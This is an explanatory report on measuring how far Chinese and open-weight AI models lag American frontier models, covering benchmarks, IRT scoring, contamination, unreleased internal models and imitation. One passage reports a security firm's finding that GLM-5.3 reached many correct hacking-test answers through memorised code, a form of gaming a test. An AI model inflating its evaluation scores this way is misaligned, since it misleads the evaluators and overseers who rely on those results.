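# Estimating a rival AI developer's lead, and how imitation changes it

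## What does it mean to say that one AI developer is ahead of another?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Roughly, one developer is ahead of another if its models can do things that the other's cannot do yet. People usually express the lead as a length of time. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. But a figure in months can mean several things, and a developer can be ahead in one sense and behind in another.

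In late 2026 the most capable models come from a few American companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the top of the field as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. The Chinese field is more crowded, with competitors including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Gul argues that outsiders often fail to see a new Chinese competitor coming because these developers have unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan makes LongCat 2.0, which reached the top three on the model marketplace OpenRouter by the end of June 2026.

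Developers want to know where their rivals stand because it tells them how much time they have. A company that believes it is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing a model before release, but it may feel unable to do so if it believes a rival is only weeks behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the American lead over China sets the limit on pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, quotes and criticises this argument. Several people in Washington told her that stricter export controls would extend the US lead and make the country more comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how far ahead would be enough. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months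 behind. Then, in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outranked a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before.

Nobody outside a developer observes its position directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closest in the autumn of 2026, when it spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing. The company's reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Such secrecy is hard to argue against, because a rival could also use the facts that would let an outsider determine Anthropic's exact position.

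### Benchmarks, training compute and open weights

Outsiders therefore infer a rival's position, mostly from how its released models perform on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used several in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 489 real problems from public software projects that a model has to fix. Anyone can read those problems, so a developer can train on them, on purpose or by accident. A held-out benchmark avoids this by keeping its questions private. CAISI wrote one called PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

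Epoch AI fits many benchmarks to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally produces a better model, so it would be a useful clue to a rival's position, but few leading developers publish it. Epoch AI estimates about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro, marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and gives none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to explain the sudden jump in ability of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, but the lack of reliable compute estimates for recent models made it difficult to tell whether extra compute was the cause.

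An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The best American ones are closed, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the model itself. Comparisons between open and closed models are often used as a proxy for comparisons between China and the US, and their results depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks.

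### Capability gap, lag and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts released models only. In a comparison of two developers, or two countries, the leader is the one with the more capable models and the follower is the one behind it. Three quantities describe the distance between them:

- The capability gap is the difference between the two on some capability scale, in points.
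- The lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, in months.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, also in months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking one. People who talk about "the gap" in months typically mean the lag. Catch-up time is a forecast, and it depends on what one assumes about the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

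Suppose that the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains 12, and the leader's best public model is 7.5 points above the follower's. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the lag is six months. The follower gains one point a month, so it needs 7.5 months to reach the leader's current level, which is the catch-up time. At steady rates, the lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate, and the catch-up time is the gap divided by the follower's rate.

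The follower takes 7.5 months to reach the leader's present level, and in that time the leader gains another 9.4 points. After a full year the gap has grown to 10.5 points and the lag to 8.4 months. The follower can close the gap only if its own rate rises above the leader's 15 points a year.

Now suppose the leader has also finished, but not released, a model three months ahead of its public one. The leader gains 3.75 points in three months, so the true gap is 11.25 points and the lag is 9 months. This is the internal lead, which counts models that developers have built but not released. The follower may also have an unreleased model. If that model is three months ahead of the follower's public one, it puts the follower 3 points higher at its slower pace, which cancels most of the leader's extra 3.75 points.

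| Models counted | Capability gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models only | 7.5 points | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Plus the leader's unreleased model | 11.25 points | 9 months | 11.25 months |
| Plus both sides' unreleased models | 8.25 points | 6.6 months | 8.25 months |

Unlike the gap in points, the lag stays the same if someone stretches or compresses the scale, because it depends only on when the leader first matched the follower's present score. This is an advantage because no existing scale of AI capability has points that are demonstrably equal in size, as degrees of temperature are. But the lag looks smaller when the leader speeds up. If the leader in the example had been gaining 30 points a year, the same 7.5 points would be a lag of only 3 months, and the follower would still need 7.5 months to gain those points.

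The same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been 8 ECI points, or four months, behind the best closed ones on average. It compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A developer's lag can also differ from the time it needs to catch up. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 matched what American developers had released about five months earlier, but projected that Chinese models would not equal Mythos Preview until March 2027, almost eight months after Kimi K3 came out.

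### Four things that people call "the lead"

Most public comparisons are between developers' best released models. In late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 led benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A comparison between countries covers only the best developer in each. In July, scaling01 had found Google behind the Chinese developers on an earlier version of this index, although the US as a whole was ahead.

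A developer's best internal model may be a good deal stronger than its best released one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the three internal models in METR's investigation finished training between July and October. All three were still unreleased when METR's report came out on 5 November. The internal model is the one that matters for questions such as which company can use AI to speed up its own research.

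Rate of progress is separate from current position, because a developer can be behind and improving faster. When scaling01 fitted trendlines to ECI scores, Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, although OpenAI's models were well ahead of Z.ai's. Anthropic was gaining 25. Rates also change. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models settle this, because from the public ones alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

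Finally, people often mistake resources for the lead itself. The American advantage in computing is very large. Executives at a Beijing summit in January 2026 estimated that US computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

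If resources translated directly into capability, the lag would be far longer. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written in August 2026, expresses some bafflement that the American companies have such a large lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and has almost the same ECI score, but if Epoch AI's estimates are right, it used about a seventh of the training compute.

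Resources are better evidence of how fast a developer will progress than of where it stands now. Some commentators mistakenly expect China to win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian argues that electricity is of little use without advanced chips, which China is short of.

### Leads in different domains

Even with all of this settled, "ahead" may have no single answer, because a developer can lead in one kind of task and trail in another. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, vary widely from one domain to the next (scores in per cent):

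| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (advanced high-school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The tie in mathematics is weak evidence of equal ability, because all four models score close to full marks, which leaves little room for a difference to show. scaling01 reports that on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

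Kimi K3 is the clearest case of an uneven model. It came first in a ranking of web-page design and tied for first with Claude Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips, but it trailed the strongest American models when British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20.

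A model can score far below its rival and still be only a few months behind, though. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model six months older, and similar in cyber to one only four months older, even though its ExploitBench score was about half of GPT-5.5's. American models had probably improved so fast at hacking that spring that a short lag produced a large gap in scores.

### Imitation

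Imitation is any use of a leader's results, methods, people or model outputs that lets a follower advance faster than it would through its own research alone. It includes hiring the leader's engineers, reconstructing a method from published hints, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Imitation makes a lead harder to keep because the leader has to do the search, including the experiments that fail, and the follower can skip much of it. Sometimes the follower only needs to learn that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model it trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some of them used several times less training compute. In the invented example, imitation would raise the follower's rate of improvement. If the follower gained 15 points a year instead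 of 12, the gap would stop growing. At 18, it would close in two and a half years, provided the follower could keep up that pace as it ran out of things to copy.

Models now hold first place for less time than they used to. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest stay, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Imitation explains only part of this change, since rivals also make their own discoveries and a model can lose first place to its own developer's next release.

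## How is a rival's lag measured from its released models, and why do the results disagree?

Most of the figures quoted in late 2026 for China's lag behind the US fall between four and nine months, though a few sources give a percentage instead. Hardly anyone disputes that the US is ahead, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Estimates of the lag's size differ mostly because evaluators choose different tests, run them differently and define catching up differently.

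### From test scores to months

Measuring a lag takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of benchmarks and decide how much weight each one gets.
2. Run the leader's and the follower's models on them under equal conditions, with the same tools and the same limit on how much text a model can produce.
3. Combine each model's results into a single ability score.
4. Plot the leader's best scores against their release dates and draw a trend line.
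5. Find the date at which that line passes through the follower's score. The time since then is the lag.

The third step needs some mathematics, because a plain average would mislead. Not every model has taken every test, and 40% on a hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for marking exams, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the model answers correctly with probability

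p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (δ) answers correctly half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is three units lower, 5%. A computer finds the θ and δ values that best fit the right and wrong answers. Nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard, since a question that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ.

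The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. When two models try the same question, δ cancels from the ratio of their odds, which then depends only on the difference between their abilities. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every question.

CAISI uses this simple version, in which questions differ only in difficulty. The ECI applies a similar formula to a model's overall score on each benchmark, but adds a slope: the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, if a model has a capability of 155 and two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, the model should score 62% on the one with a slope of 0.1 and 88% on the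 one with a slope of 0.4. Without slopes, a benchmark on which scores rise quickly within one generation of models would seem to show a larger gain in capability than one on which they rise slowly. The formula doesn't determine the units of the scale, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two.

CAISI fits a straight trend line through only the models that beat everything their country had released before, starting with OpenAI's o1. The choice of starting point affects the estimated lag. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 8 points equals about seven months at 14 points a year and 16 months at 6 points a year.

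### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two?

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The questions in two of the benchmarks, PortBench and a part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, are not public. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that its set-up was not lowering the model's scores, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It estimated abilities with a fit that covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gave each of the five domains equal weight.

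DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day before it, scored 1260 ± 28. CAISI's points are θ in different units, chosen so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 times 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which gives a factor of 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, either factor gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 93%.

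CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months because it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which was about that old. If American models went from roughly 800 to 1260 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, they gained about 55 points a month, so the margin of ± 28 points equals only half a month in either direction.

That margin covers the statistical error within CAISI's set of tests, and the choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, the model is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference of six months comes mainly from which benchmarks are included, as CAISI's scores for the individual tests suggest (in per cent):

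| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, hidden) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, hidden part) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
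| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three benchmarks, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report, and by at most 7 points on the other six. It beats Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, although it scores about 200 points lower than that model on CAISI's combined measure. An evaluator who had tested only mathematics could reasonably have concluded that DeepSeek was less than three months behind.

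Estimates of the lag also disagreed for GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which implies a lag of two months or less. CAISI estimated a lag of six months overall, based on a match with GPT-5.2, and four months in hacking, based on a match with Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6.

CAISI estimated the hacking figure with a separate fit, and the gap between the two results shows a weakness in the method. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at every task. If a model is strong in mathematics and weak at long software tasks, its combined score falls somewhere between the two, depending on how much of each the evaluator included.

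### The competing figures

Epoch AI has published two general comparisons, one between Chinese and American models and one between open-weight and closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the newest open-weight models matched closed ones released a few months earlier. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial-data company's research arm, give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures up to June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the figure for October.

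The latest estimates come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, who used a version of the ECI restricted to hacking, and from two articles on American policy, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

| Source | Comparison | Date or period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China and US, many benchmarks | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
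| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford's AI Index | China and US | 2026 edition | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US | July 2026 | 6 months (hacking: 4) |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | China and US | May, June and October 2026 | 9%, 6% and 3% |
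| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | By November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | China and US, dozens of tests | About 1 December 2026 | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | China and US | Early December 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The agreement among the last few rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk did not test any models. It started from Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months, noted that most other estimates are close to it, and added its own estimate of two months for models that American companies hold back before release. Epoch AI's average covers 2023 to 2025, so it cannot show whether the lag widened or narrowed in the autumn of 2026.

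Numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. Barry's six-to-seven-month gap is in hacking, but Tom's Hardware described it as a gap "in intelligence". The nine months in that article's headline is a forecast of what could happen if restrictions on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back. Someone who read only the headline might well take the figure for a measurement.

Much of the recent testing has been on hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities that CAISI published on 17 September. Even within hacking, the estimated lag depends on the kind of test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains how AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6,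 which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios, and because a model with enough hacking skill may still fail a long attack through poor planning. But for anyone worried about real attacks, the ability to complete a long one is arguably what matters.

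### Which tests, and who has trained on them

Someone who picks the benchmark after seeing the scores can support almost any conclusion about a model's position. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly ahead on one of the mathematics tests.

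Developers can also train towards the tests they expect others to use. Even without contamination, which is training on the questions themselves, they can collect practice material that closely resembles a well-known benchmark. Interconnects describes this as standard at a remarkable number of developers, many of which buy data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores directly affect its share price. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

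Memorised answers can inflate scores on hacking tests too. The security firm Irregular found that memorised code had contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This alone does not show that GLM-5.3's lag is longer than its scores suggest, because closed models also used memorised code. An evaluator would have to find that GLM-5.3 benefited more from it than they did.

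Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models* provides some evidence for this, since its lag estimates are about four months longer on private tests than on public ones.

CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this explanation without proving it. The model trails badly on both tests with hidden questions, but it also trails badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. All three tests are hard, and no model comes close to a full score on them. DeepSeek may have trained towards the popular benchmarks, or its model may be worse at unfamiliar and difficult problems, and either would produce these scores. To tell which is true, someone would have to write new questions in the exact style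 of a public benchmark and see whether the model's score falls.

### Scores near 100%, and percentages mistaken for time

The formula for success rates shows how quickly a test stops separating models as their scores approach 100%. Assume the 460-point difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, with CAISI's more precise conversion:

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference |
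|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in all three rows. An evaluator who used only easy tasks would see the two models score less than ten points apart and might call them nearly equal.

Saturation of this kind explains the ties in mathematics, but not all of CAISI's results. On SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 74% and GPT-5.5 about 80%, so both have plenty of room to improve. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of success on these two tests are only 1.3 to 1.5 times DeepSeek's, compared with 4 to 5 times on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. (Odds calculated from a benchmark's average score tend to differ less between models than odds on a single task, because the average includes tasks that both models always solve or always fail.) Training towards public tests, or a real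 difference between kinds of task, must account for the rest.

Another problem with percentage gaps is that they depend on where a scale starts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on the ECI (149.2 against 158.7). Both percentages are correct, but neither has meaning apart from its scale, since zero on the ECI does not represent a complete absence of ability.

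For this reason, Stanford's 2.7% and Bloomberg's 3% do not contradict the estimates in months. If they were percentages of an ECI score, 3% would be nearly 5 points, or about four months at 14 points a year. The percentages come from other scales, so this conversion is only an illustration, but it shows that a gap that sounds negligible can correspond to the lag that several other sources report. The 3% is a difference in scores, not a share of the distance or of the time, so it does not show that China has practically caught up.

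A percentage from a single scale can still show whether a gap is growing or shrinking, as long as the scale stays the same. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap averaged 10–15% in the year to mid-2026, then fell to 6% in June and about 3% in October, which is reasonable evidence that Chinese models gained ground on the tests it follows. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index appears to show the opposite. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August Claude Opus 5 had 63 points on that index, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had 60. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and the gap had grown to 18 points.

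Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 13 points worse than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two readings, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. American developers also released stronger models in those months. Separating the effects of these two causes would require scores for the August models under the November method.

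### Equal conditions

Even on one benchmark, a model's score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. For long tasks, the most important setting is the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Weighting counts the text a model writes in full and the text it reads for much less. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its token budgets, its instructions to the models and the software they use to act.

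When every model gets the same number of tokens, one that needs more steps to reach an answer will run out sooner, and its developer could object that customers would simply let it continue. The same number of tokens also doesn't cost the same for every model. On the August version of the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34, so a buyer could run GLM-5.3 more than three times for the price of one Opus 5 run. The Chinese lag would probably be shorter if models were compared at equal cost, but an equal-token test is better for finding out what a developer is able to build.

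Smaller details of the test setup also affect the results. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. That is enough to change the ranking on tests where the leading models are within a few points of each other. The Decoder reports that AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its hacking tests and may therefore have slightly underestimated them.

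CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that a refusal to help with hacking would not look like an inability to do it. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the results describe models somewhat stronger at hacking than the ones ordinary customers can use.

### Who stands for each side, and what counts as catching up

In 2026, comparing open-weight with closed models is nearly the same as comparing China with the US, but in earlier years the two comparisons gave different results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were three months behind closed ones on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models averaged seven months behind US ones over almost the same period. One reason is that some of the best open-weight models were American then. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024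 with the same ECI score as GPT-4o, which was two months older, while the best Chinese model scored several points lower.

The other reason is that Epoch AI used different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For China, it takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds when the leading American model was last no more than one point above it. For open-weight models, it re-estimates the ECI on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of them. The open model therefore counts as caught up unless the closed one is clearly better.

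Epoch AI calculates that the lag would lengthen from four months to six if the open model's best estimate had to be higher. The gap of 8 ECI points supports the six-month figure, because the leader gains 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8.

Such rules can change the estimated lag of a single model by months, even when the scores are the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI. With a tolerance of one point, it counts as equal to GPT-5, which was the leading model until 7 October 2025, so its lag at release was six and a half months. Without the tolerance, the lag is measured from the day before GPT-5 came out and is eight and a half months. With Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, which passed 149.2 in July 2025, the lag is a little over nine months.

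The measured lag also depends on which model represents China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May, but four days before V4 Pro's release, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0 on the ECI. Using Kimi K2.6 instead gives a lag of only five months on the same day. The two models' error ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which ranks higher.

The lag measured on a given day also depends on how recently the follower released a model. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out on 20 April. By 18 May the lag had grown to six months, because no better Chinese model had appeared. The next day Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag dropped to about five months again. Someone could therefore make China appear to be catching up or falling behind by choosing to measure on the day of a release or the day before one. Averages over many months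 avoid this problem, but they react slowly to real changes.

Finally, old scores change when Epoch AI refits the index with new results. At the end of 2025, its best estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 144.6, and no Chinese model was within a point of OpenAI's o3. This put the lag at seven and a half months on 1 December, the day DeepSeek-V3.2 came out. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, which is within a point of o3, so the same rule gives a lag of less than six months for the same day. Differences of a month or two between published estimates are therefore too small to be meaningful.

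### Can anyone check CAISI's results?

Keeping PortBench's questions hidden protects it from contamination, but it also prevents anyone outside CAISI from checking the test for errors or for tasks that happen to suit American models. CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, which sets the rules on exporting AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer has obvious grounds to distrust a CAISI finding that its model is much worse than advertised.

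It is less obvious which result the department would want, because a long lag suggests that export controls are working and a short one suggests that the country needs stricter ones. The department's interest in the outcome is a reason to look for checks on the measurement, but it doesn't show that the measurement is biased in a particular direction.

CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out the most damaging suspicion, that it ran many tests and published those on which DeepSeek did badly. It does not show that the set was a fair sample of what people use AI for, and the commitment does not carry over from one evaluation to the next. By July, CAISI had added the hacking test ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2. The estimated lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the two estimates are based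 on partly different benchmarks.

Tests written by other organizations offer a better check. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the hidden part of ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points, almost the same as its 34-point gap on PortBench. The ECI also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5. In hacking, AISI's short tasks and CAISI's separate fit both match GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI are not wholly independent, since they evaluated Kimi K3 together, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports, but AISI answers to the British government and CAISI to the American one.

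The hidden tests still expose questions to American developers more than to Chinese ones. CAISI can run Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, so their developers never see the questions, but it has to send the questions to closed American models through cloud services. There is no evidence that an American company has collected the questions and trained on them, but over years of use they gradually become less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones. A developer disputing CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag could ask a third party to write new questions and give them to every model on the same day.

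## What can be learned about work that a rival has not released?

All these estimates leave out models that developers have built but not released, so they usually understate what a developer can do. A newly trained model needs weeks of safety testing. It may cost too much to run for millions of customers, and releasing it can make the company legally responsible for what customers do with it. Release also gives rivals something to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers to train its own model when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new one.

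### How far ahead are internal models?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using it. During those weeks, anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated its capabilities. At the rate that scaling01 estimated for Anthropic, 25 ECI points a year, the underestimate would be about 3 points. It was probably larger, because Mythos Preview was an unusually big improvement over the models before it.

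METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a second measurement, on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR calls the three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead and equates that with about a month of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared the data points on METR's chart and found that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. That is three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. The two estimates nearly agree in points but differ in time because they assume different rates of progress.

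A general index may miss what matters most about such a model. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many general skills. If so, the AECI understates the internal lead most in the work that produces the next model.

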